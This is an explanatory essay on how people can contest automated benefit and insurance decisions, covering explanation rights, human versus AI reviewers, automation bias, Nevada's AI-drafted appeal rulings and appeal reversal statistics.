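Judging an explanation by how people feel about it is also risky, because a polite explanation that hides a mistake might still make a decision seem fairer. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found in an online experiment that explanations and appeals made decisions seem fairer. That is worth something, especially to people who value taking part in decisions for its own sake.

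### The €10 phone contract

In the case behind the leading European ruling on what people must be told, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

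In October 2019, an Austrian court held that this was not enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to make the firm provide more. CK went to court again. An expert whom the judges appointed thought the firm should disclose the data it had used, the formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true. (Without such a comparison, a firm could describe a method that it never used.)

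In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR's right to information about an automated decision exists mainly to let people state their views and contest the decision. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person affected to understand which of their data it used. Complex calculations do not excuse the firm from this duty. It also cannot just send a formula or describe every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

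That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider a weak basis for reversal. The ruling also gives people other information. The judges pointed out that the GDPR separately entitles people to see their personal data and check that it is correct, which covers the first of the three grounds. They also held that the firm had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one that lost her the contract, if the two did differ. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR might also entitle people to test a model themselves and to learn whether equally good models give different results. The court recognized neither of these rights, and it did not adopt the expert's list.

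### Secrets and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if disclosure would endanger such a secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

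This is a sensible way to separate two interests, because a vendor mainly wants to keep its method from competitors, and CK was not a competitor. But requiring a regulator or judge to rule on each claim of secrecy is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favor and the ruling in Luxembourg. That is a long delay in a dispute over a phone contract, and it would be far too long for someone who needs home care.

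What-if tests avoid part of the problem by letting people learn how a system behaves without seeing the code, but enough tests can also reveal the method. Suppose the formula used in Pell's case adds a fixed amount of time for each of 60 yes-or-no answers. She already knows her own result, so she could reconstruct the formula with 60 tests, each changing one answer. If the state allowed ten tests per person, six people could reconstruct it by pooling their results.

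A bank might reasonably object to that, but it is hard to see what a state would lose. A formula that determines how much care people receive works much like a law, and states publish their laws. Other people's privacy is a better reason for limits. Huang and Grote warn that repeated tests of a learned model can expose sensitive information, and they would let the number of tests depend on what is at stake.

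Agencies also worry that people will game a system they understand. People can do this only if they can change what the agency records without changing the fact behind it. Pratt can't alter his employer's wage report, so telling him that the state used it poses no such risk. Pell could exaggerate her difficulties next year if she knew which answers mattered most, although the nurse would be there to observe her. Huang and Grote add that privileged people tend to be better at gaming, so it can increase inequality. Secrecy raises the same concern, since well-connected people are the most likely to find out how a secret system works.

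Fraud detection is the hardest case because if a city explains exactly how it selects homes for inspection, people who rent illegally will learn what to avoid. But the city can keep its selection method confidential and still tell an accused owner what he allegedly did, on which dates, and what evidence it has. Participants in the holiday-rental study wanted this information most. If the city has no evidence apart from the risk score, it should investigate further before it sends the letter.

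### A letter that Pratt could use

The letters in Idaho and Michigan gave people little to argue with. A useful letter to Pratt would fit on one page:

> Dear Mr. Pratt,
>
> We have refused your application of June 3 because we think you earn more than $2,000 a month, the limit in section 12 of the benefit law. We do not know what you earn now. Software estimated it, mainly from your employer's report that you earned an average of $2,400 a month from January to March. If that figure had been $1,900, we would have approved your application. We did not consider any change in your pay since March 31. The other facts we used are on the back of this letter, with the source and date of each. You can ask us to change this decision if any of these facts is wrong or if we have missed something, such as a cut in your hours. Pay stubs or a letter from your employer would help. You have until August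 5 to call, write or visit us. The legal aid office can help you for free, and its number is below. Section 30 of the benefit law allows us to use this software. You can ask for your full file, which explains how the software works, and you can test how other facts would have changed your result.

The most valuable words in the notice may be "January to March." If the state wrote only that Pratt's income was too high, he might assume it knew about his new hours and had some other reason to refuse him. With the dates, he can see the problem in seconds. The sentence about what the state did not consider matters almost as much, because people can't easily notice that something is missing from a calculation they have never seen.

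The letter leaves out the 30 percent estimate and the 35 models that would have approved Pratt. Both belong in the file, where a lawyer can use them. Because the models disagreed, the state should also have an official call Pratt before it refuses him.

Pell's letter would also need to include the comparison with last year's answers, the nurse's notes and the legal standard for care. Because she already receives care, the letter should explain how to ask to keep her 42 hours during the appeal, the deadline for asking, and that she might have to repay the cost.

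Before using such a letter, an agency can test it by putting a deliberate mistake, such as an old wage figure, into sample copies and counting how many readers find it and know what to send in response. Asking readers whether they understood would be easier but less reliable. The participants Schmude and colleagues interviewed became more confident after hearing explanations but had trouble judging how much they had understood.

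## Who should decide the challenge, and how soon?

Once Pratt has sent in his pay stubs, the state has to decide who reviews them, how long he waits and what the reviewer may do about the refusal. It could give the job to the official who refused him, a colleague, a second piece of software, an outside reviewer or a judge. These choices are separate, since a clerk can have the power to approve a claim on the spot, and a judge without a backlog can rule within a week.

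### A human or a better machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the law should give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of the human decision many of them want. At a minimum, this would require that the software not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual performance standards. He limits the argument to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and can predict from past data, such as welfare eligibility and bail. Because people design the software and choose its data, he thinks a right to a human decision can only sensibly mean that a human reviews the case after the machine has classified the person, which makes the dispute one about appeals.

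Huq's main argument is about accuracy. Like Powell in *Mathews*, he looks at mistakes across all cases, and he thinks machines usually make fewer than humans when predicting. A human who corrects the machine may therefore add more mistakes than he removes. Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode risk scores and made the predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.

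Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer who sees only the same file decides 80 percent of the 1,000 correctly. He corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes but wrongly approves 180 of the 900 claims the software rightly refused, so mistakes rise from 100 to 200. If claimants send new evidence that makes him right 95 percent of the time, he corrects 95 mistakes and adds 45, and the total falls to 50.

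Huq's argument is therefore strong against a human who second-guesses the software using the same file, but much weaker against one who has new evidence. The probation officers were predicting the future, which no document could settle, whereas Pratt can prove what he is paid. Even the worse reviewer gets 80 people the money they are owed, so anyone who thinks a wrongful denial is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful grant should prefer him to no reviewer.

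The most common reason for wanting a human reviewer is that a case has unusual facts. An automated background check kept Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, from getting federal housing assistance until a conscientious official investigated and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Huq accepts that people like Taylor have information the software lacks, and that agencies may have financial reasons not to correct bad records. He still thinks the law should consider the overall mix of wrongful decisions and push agencies to build better machines. But a well-calibrated machine can still be wrong about Taylor, as it can about Pratt. She needed someone to investigate, though software that accepts documents and prompts for missing ones could do some of that work. Her case therefore supports a right to add evidence and have it checked more than it supports a right to a human reviewer.

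On dignity, Huq doubts that people feel more respected by a hurried official who judges them than by a machine that doesn't. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to for that reason. Pell has to describe how she bathes and uses the toilet, and she might prefer to type it. Someone else might feel insulted that no person listened, so an agency would do better to let people choose.

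### Following the law and using discretion

Huq also considers the hope that a human might show mercy, but replies that mercy is a favor and nobody has a right to it. That reply doesn't cover discretion that the law requires. Eligibility for unemployment benefits, for example, often depends on whether a worker had "good cause" to quit, and a claimant is entitled to have someone judge that. Huq himself considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element.

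Language models have improved a lot since he wrote. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would let her collect the full $750,000. Some judges had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had a looser standard, which told them to decide which state was more closely connected to the dispute and use its law. The researchers also varied which party deserved more sympathy.

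The judges reached the legally correct result 52 percent of the time, close to chance, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so every time. Posner and Saran note that judges applying the looser standard may have been using the discretion it gave them, but that can't excuse departures from the fixed rule. In their earlier experiment with a war crimes case, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), judges gave more weight to how sympathetic the defendant was, while the models, like law students, mostly followed precedent. Some legal scholars think judges are right to bend a rule that produces an unjust result, which would make the models' perfect score partly a defect.

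So a current model is probably a better reviewer than a tired official when the task is to apply a clear rule to settled facts. But the judges in the car accident case received written findings of fact, whereas most benefits appeals are disputes about the facts.

### Officials who defer to software

A human reviewer who accepts whatever the software recommends adds little. In 2020, Huq saw no strong evidence of this tendency, called automation bias, with machine learning. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. Effort matters in appeals too, because an official can usually accept a recommendation with a signature but has to write out reasons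 for rejecting it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. An experienced unemployment referee should therefore show less of this bias than the participants in most experiments.

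Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Research reviewed in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) suggests that people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. Algorithms can also help reviewers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that an algorithm can improve decisions by prompting staff to discuss important information more fully.

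An agency can measure the problem in its own office. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a standard method, which is to count how often people who were right at first switch to a wrong answer after seeing the software's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public classified aircraft in ten scenarios and could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. An agency could make the same comparison using old appeals. If officials defer to a colleague's mistaken advice as readily as to the software's, replacing the software won't solve the problem.

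*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research which found that people rely less on a recommendation when they are asked to decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase that reliance. They help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch, so a recommendation should cite the page of the file behind each finding. Without measures like these, the promise that a caseworker has the final say is a "comforting but shaky reassurance," a phrase *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses in discussing a benefits tool called Avola.

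### Nevada's drafted rulings

Four years after the pandemic began, Nevada still had more than 10,000 unresolved unemployment appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Hiring more referees was difficult because the job requires specialized legal knowledge, the employment department's chief information officer said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

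The state's answer was the Google tool for appeals, which drafts a ruling for a referee to approve after the referee has held the hearing. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent. That figure can hardly describe ordinary use, since The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in 2026 that the department was still weeks away from using the tool. Disappointing accuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked documents, though the department's director said that staff had fixed both faults.

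The contract requires a success rate of 90 percent, as judged by state workers. At that rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts would be wrong. Referees who caught nine out of ten bad drafts would sign 100 wrong rulings, and referees who caught half would sign 500. The number of wrong rulings therefore depends as much on how well the referees check the drafts as on the tool's accuracy.

The time savings are also uneven. The tool takes five minutes and human review adds 10 to 30, so the simplest appeals, which take only ten minutes without the tool, could take longer with it. The tool saves the most time on the most complicated appeals, where a referee has the most to check. The backlog has meanwhile subsided, so the state has less reason to hurry.

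Nevada's referees have one advantage over most reviewers, because they hear the witnesses before any draft exists. The department could ask each referee to write down the result and the main reasons before opening the draft. This would take a few minutes and would show how often referees change their minds after reading the draft. Ho and colleagues report that a committee is to monitor the system every quarter after launch, and it could use these notes to track those changes.

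### A second model as the reviewer

An agency could save even the referee's time by having a second model check the first, but this helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in a share *p* of cases and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, both are wrong in a share *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) of cases. Suppose each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases, so the second model repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes. If the correlation is 0.25, both are wrong in 3.25 percent of cases, so the second model repeats about a third.

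A correlation of 0.25 is realistic for pairs of language models judging the same claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that figure from tests of 15 models from five families. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate shared errors. Using more accurate models doesn't solve the problem either, because their mistakes overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern, and also found more overlap among models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

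A different model still notices some new defects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that the overlap in defects was 52 percent between two reviews by the same model and 37 to 46 percent between reviews by different models. Changing the type of AI may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized grading models and general language models made mistakes in the same places, even when the researchers used each vendor's more capable version.

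None of these tests involved benefits appeals, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Choosing a different model also can't make up for missing evidence. A wage report that ends in March doesn't show that Pratt's hours fell in May, so any model that reads only that report will refuse him again.

A second model could still be useful if it reads the new evidence and can reverse a refusal but not uphold one. Wisconsin similarly let its software release claims but never deny them. If the model finds that Pratt's pay stubs prove his case, the state pays him that day. Otherwise, a person decides. The state would pay some people it shouldn't, and it could check a sample of approvals to estimate how many.

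### Inside or outside the agency

A colleague of the first official is the quickest human reviewer. That is enough for Pratt if the colleague looks at the pay stubs and has the authority to approve him. Pell's problem is harder if the nurse's answers were right and the formula was wrong, because a colleague has to use the same formula. A court can strike a formula down, as the judge in Idaho did, but that took years. Courts are also poorly suited to deciding how many hours Pell needs because, as Caputo observes, judges who review an agency's reasoning often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct.

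Independent reviewers outside the agency can fill this gap if they consider the case from scratch and are free to disagree with the software. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare plan, has such a system for refused treatments. Medicare pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer keeps the money when it refuses a treatment, which is a good reason not to let it make the final decision. A patient first appeals to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, as KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) explains. Few patients file even a first appeal, so it matters that they don't have to file a second. Private Medicaid plans and plans on the federal insurance marketplace don't have this kind of automatic medical review.

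The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that automatic outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. An insurer that knows an outsider will read the file has a reason to reverse its weakest denials early. That incentive might help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47 percent for private Medicaid plans and 43 percent for marketplace plans.

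The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The three markets cover different patients and treatments, and a reversal may only mean that the doctor sent a missing document. UnitedHealth reversed 81 percent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, even though no automatic review would have followed. Even if the inspector general is right, the incentive applies only to denials that someone appeals, so an insurer could handle those carefully and keep denying other requests as before.

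Automatic review would suit decisions like Pell's, where the person is ill and the agency has a budget to protect. But the reviewer would need access to the formula and the power to set it aside. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends an impartial second look with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

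While an appeal is pending, either Pell or the state bears the risk of a mistake. If the state cuts her hours at once and she turns out to be right, she has gone without care. If it keeps paying and she turns out to be wrong, it may never recover the money. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court put the second risk on the state for welfare recipients, and an agency or legislature can make the same choice for other benefits.

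Let *p* be the chance that the person is right, *h* the harm of a month without the benefit to someone who is right, and *b* the cost of paying a month's benefit to someone who is wrong. Interim protection is worthwhile if *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *h*). At $20 an hour, Pell's 13 hours a week cost about $1,130 a month. If a month without them would do her $3,400 worth of harm through falls and missed meals, the state should keep paying as long as she has at least a 25 percent chance of being right. For someone with savings who would later get every dollar back, the harm might be only $200, and the required chance rises to 85 percent.

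A longer wait increases both costs, but it can change the answer because harm often doesn't grow steadily. A family that misses one month's rent may owe a late fee, and after three months it may lose its home. Slow appeals therefore strengthen the case for interim protection, though they also make it more expensive. The state risks $520 if it decides Pell's appeal in two weeks, and more than $3,300 if it takes the 90 days that Medicaid rules normally allow.

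Keeping a benefit in place doesn't help applicants, who don't have one yet. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, was eligible for Medicaid in 2025, but an error in the state's benefits system left her without coverage. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, report that the state reversed its mistake only after months of pushback, and that Noon wanted to give up several times. In Nevada, people waiting for unemployment benefits told the television station KTNV that they faced eviction and struggled to feed their families. A state could make provisional payments to applicants like Pratt once they produce a document that would prove their claim if genuine.

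Urgent appeals could go on a fast track. For prior authorization, federal rules generally treat a request as urgent if the standard wait could seriously jeopardize the patient's life, health or ability to recover. KFF found that the median time to answer a standard request in 2025 was about a day, so the legal time limits mainly protect patients whose requests take far longer. For benefits, a similar test could be whether someone is about to lose a home or essential care.

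Easy appeals should get a fast track too, even when they aren't urgent. An official can read Pratt's pay stubs in five minutes, and making him wait behind people who need a two-hour hearing helps nobody. Software could sort the queue without deciding the appeals. But deadlines do harm if officials can meet them only by approving whatever the software drafts.

### People who lose

Most of the reasons for an appeal concern people who should win it, but research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that an appeal can also matter to those who lose. As Abiri summarizes it, people are more willing to accept an unfavorable decision if the authorities explain it in a way that shows neutrality, respect and a willingness to listen. Tyler and others also link fair treatment to obeying the law afterwards. Huq notes that Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the evidence for that link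 in 2017. People who already trust officials may be more likely both to feel fairly treated and to obey the law, in which case a hearing would not cause either.

This research also leaves open whether the listener has to be human. Software can give a person reasons and a chance to reply, and in Yurrita Semperena's experiment, explanations and appeals made automated decisions seem fairer. Huq suspects that the wish for a human is partly habit, and that what seems cold today will seem normal to the next generation. An agency should ask people who lost how they were treated, and separately check whether reviewers catch errors.

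Public acceptance still affects how much good a system can do. Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using it and let people choose where to look. They found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

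## How often do appeals succeed in benefits programs?

In American and British benefits programs, the share of people who win their appeals ranges from about one in six to nearly all, depending on the program, the reviewer and what counts as winning.

Most figures in the table come from the Social Security Administration, the health policy research group KFF, and the inspector general of the federal health department. A dash means the figure is missing or not comparable with the others.

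| Program | Year | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Reviewer | New evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disability, reconsideration | Fiscal 2025 | 64% of initial claims | – | 16% | Another official, on paper | Yes |
| US disability, hearing | Fiscal 2025 | 84% of reconsiderations | – | 50%, or 60% without dismissals | Administrative law judge | Yes |
| US disability, federal court | Fiscal 2025 | 33% of hearings | – | 65% sent back to the agency | Federal judge | Rarely |
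| British disability benefit | Recent years | – | – | About two-thirds of hearings | Independent tribunal | Yes |
| Wisconsin unemployment | 2019 | – | – | 35% of claimants' appeals | Administrative law judge | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage, all services | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | The insurer | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage, large insurers, standard requests | 2025 | 12% | – | 67% | Mainly the insurer | Yes |
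| Private Medicaid plans, large insurers, standard requests | 2025 | 14% | – | 47% | Mainly the insurer | Yes |
| Federal marketplace plans, large insurers, standard requests | 2025 | 18% | – | 43% | Mainly the insurer | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admission | June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | The insurer | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | The insurer | Yes |
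| Medicare Advantage, long-term hospital | June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | The insurer | Yes |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization | Fiscal 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | A Medicare contractor | Yes |

### Disability benefits in the United States

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Social Security Administration, officials made 2,246,542 initial decisions on disability claims and denied 64 percent of them. They also decided 584,625 reconsiderations and approved 16 percent. Administrative law judges closed 277,740 cases, approving 50 percent, denying 33 percent and dismissing 16 percent. Federal courts decided 13,587 cases and sent 65 percent back to the agency.

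These numbers cover what each office did in one year and don't follow the same claims from one stage to the next. Someone who lost in August 2025 might not get a reconsideration until 2026, or see a judge until 2027. So we can't divide the 584,625 reconsiderations by the 1.44 million initial denials and conclude that 41 percent of people appeal.

Suppose an agency normally denies a million claims a year, and 400,000 of those denials are reconsidered the following year. If the agency clears a backlog and denies 1.5 million claims in a single year, the ratio of that year's reconsiderations to its denials falls from 40 to 27 percent, even though people appeal as often as before. To find the true appeal rate, the agency would have to follow one year's denials until the deadline for appealing had passed.

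The judges' 50 percent approval rate counts dismissed cases in the total. Judges usually dismiss a case because the person missed the hearing or asked for it too late, without deciding whether the person is disabled. Judges approved about 60 percent of the cases they did not dismiss.

The courts' 65 percent measures something different. A federal court reviews whether the agency applied the law correctly and had enough evidence, rather than deciding the disability claim afresh. If the agency fell short on either, the court usually tells it to make a new decision. The agency may then deny the claim again, so a person can win in court and still not get benefits.

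Judges handled fewer than half as many cases as the officials who did reconsiderations, but approved more people, about 139,000 compared with 94,000. Judges see the person, often have newer medical records, and conduct a fresh review, while reconsideration mostly means rereading the file. The people who reach a judge have also kept going after two refusals, and some have become sicker in the meantime. The figures therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the hearing itself, but they show that losing a reconsideration is a poor reason to give up.

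### British tribunals and American unemployment appeals

Britain's main disability benefit for working-age adults, the Personal Independence Payment, has a similar sequence. A health professional assesses the claimant, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions awards points for difficulties with tasks such as washing and preparing food. Claimants who disagree must first ask the department to reconsider, and can then go to an independent tribunal. Claimants have won about two-thirds of tribunal hearings in recent years, according to Ministry of Justice statistics.

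The British two-thirds figure leaves out people whose appeals succeeded before a hearing. The department can change its decision once it sees the appeal, and if the claimant accepts the new award, the case ends. The figure also includes people who already had an award and wanted a larger one, whereas almost everyone in the American disability figures had received nothing. British claimants may bring new evidence only about their condition at the time of the decision, but an American judge can generally consider how a claimant's health has changed since the first refusal. This is one reason the British figure is not directly comparable with the American 50 or 60 percent.

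Federal law requires every state to offer people who are denied unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. Claimants can testify and bring documents, so Pratt could submit pay stubs as evidence.

Wisconsin's 35 percent reversal rate for claimants is from 2019, and one state's pre-pandemic record is a weak guide to the rest of the country today. Wisconsin's record does show why it matters who filed the appeals in other states' figures. Employers filed 16 percent of Wisconsin's appeals that year. An employer who wins takes benefits away from a worker, so a reversal rate that combined both kinds of appeal would count some workers' losses as successes.

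### Two figures for Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses data that insurers must submit to the government. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials (about 470,000), and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed (about 380,000). About 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

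In a partial denial, an insurer might approve 10 therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14. If it approved two more on appeal, that would count as a reversal, just as approving an entire hospital stay would.

KFF calculated a 67 percent reversal rate for Medicare Advantage in 2025. It calculated this rate differently from its earlier figure, so the difference between the two does not show that insurers became stricter on appeal or that their first decisions improved.

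The 2024 figure covers the whole market and combines urgent and standard requests. The 2025 figure comes from percentages that insurers posted on their websites under the new federal rule. It covers only standard requests at the largest insurers, which together have 69 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers did not have to report how many appeals they had received, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership.

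Weighting alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 9,000 appeals and reverses 90 percent of them, while the other receives 1,000 and reverses 40 percent. Together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 appeals, or 85 percent. An analyst who knows only the two rates and the membership would weight the rates equally and get 65 percent.

Real insurers differ about as much. In 2024, members of CVS Health's plans appealed 19.9 percent of denials, while members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 percent. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90 percent of the standard denials that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 40 percent.

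In the 2025 data, some insurers may have counted only their own reviews. Under the government's guidance, insurers should count every level of appeal, including outside review, but KFF notes that this instruction seems to have been added in early 2026, shortly before the data were due. An insurer that reported zero reversals also didn't have to say whether it had rejected every appeal or received none. A rule the government proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the actual counts.

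The 2025 figures for private Medicaid and marketplace plans have the same gaps, and their averages also hide large differences between insurers. Reversal rates ranged from 22 to 81 percent among the Medicaid insurers KFF examined, and from 16 to 54 percent among the marketplace insurers. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes how Bloomberg journalists analyzed the same disclosures and found that patients at five large insurers won about half of their appeals. That is a reasonable summary for a patient deciding whether to appeal, though the figure for her own plan would be more useful.

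Denial rates are also hard to compare, because insurers differ in how often they require approval. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance denied 4.2 percent, but Elevance required approval far more often and received 3.0 requests per member to UnitedHealth's 1.0. Multiplying each denial rate by requests per member gives 128 denials per 1,000 members at UnitedHealth and 126 at Elevance.

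Appeals succeeded much less often in traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, than in Medicare Advantage. Patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of traditional Medicare's prior authorization denials in fiscal 2022, and 28.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. The success rate ranged from 22.2 percent for certain hospital procedures to 63.9 percent for medical equipment. Traditional Medicare then required advance approval only for a short list of services, including surgery that can be cosmetic and regular ambulance rides, so the difference from Medicare Advantage may reflect what people were requesting more than who reviewed the appeals.

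### Care after a hospital stay

Most prior authorization requests are approved, but an average over 53 million of them can hide what happens to the most important ones. In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General published two reports on patients who needed further care after leaving the hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facilities that provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers inpatient rehabilitation, for example after a stroke, and long-term hospitals for people with several serious conditions.

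Both reports examine requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. Applied to 1,000 requests for each kind of care, their rates give these numbers:

| Type of care | Denied | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility | 120 | 22 | 21 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 540 | 167 | 72 |
| Long-term hospital | 650 | 234 | 84 |

Nursing facilities have the highest reversal rate, 95 percent, but the fewest reversals. Long-term hospitals have the lowest rate, 36 percent, yet appeals there change four times as many decisions per 1,000 requests as in nursing facilities, because insurers deny many more requests and patients appeal more of the denials. Someone who looked only at reversal rates would send investigators to nursing facility cases and might overlook long-term hospitals, where appeals change the most decisions.

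KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the 95 percent. Losing at the automatic outside review lowers the plan's published Medicare quality rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to grant those it gets.

But the same insurers faced the same outside review in all three kinds of care, and they gave in to only about two-fifths of the appeals over rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. Money could explain some of the difference. In traditional Medicare, an average stay costs about $16,000 in a nursing facility, $24,000 in rehabilitation and $43,000 in a long-term hospital, so an insurer has more reason to fight appeals over long-term hospital stays. More of the nursing facility denials may also have been wrong.

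AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the inspector general had ignored the context of the denials, including missing documents, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A missing document could explain a denial that the insurer reverses once the hospital sends it. It is harder to believe that missing documents explain nearly all the reversals at UnitedHealth, which reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing facility denials that people appealed. Even if they do, UnitedHealth could have asked for the documents before it issued the denials.

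Patients who won their appeals still had to wait. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, appeals over nursing facility stays took six days on average, and 17 percent took ten days or more. LeadingAge represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, who gain when insurers approve more stays, but its figures come from the inspector general. Patients usually spend those days in the hospital, and many Medicare Advantage plans charge them for each day.

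The averages also hide that insurers refused 40 percent of the requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Some insurers said that these patients could go back to their nursing home and receive occasional therapy there. Others suggested that people with severe conditions, such as dementia, could not participate meaningfully in daily therapy. That may be true of a particular patient, but if insurers assumed it of nursing home residents in general, they would repeat the same error across many cases, and each family would have to contest it separately.

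### Which denials came from software?

None of the reversal rates in the table is for automated decisions. In some programs, people made the decisions. State examiners decide American disability claims, although the Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to identify claims likely to qualify for quick approval. Officials decide the British claims, and Wisconsin's 2019 figures are from the year before the state hired Google.

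Private insurers increasingly use AI to review requests, but the published data don't separate the denials it influenced from the rest, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether a high reversal rate is due to bad software, careless staff or late paperwork. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would go further and make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

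Some older evidence suggests that staff and ordinary software both contribute to wrongful denials. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined a sample of case files and traced most of the wrongly refused payments to human error, such as overlooking a document, and to systems that the insurer had not programmed or updated correctly.

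### The naviHealth algorithm

The best-known dispute over AI and health insurance concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also reviews requests for other insurers. In the inspector general's data, naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facility admission and denied 14 percent of those it handled. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

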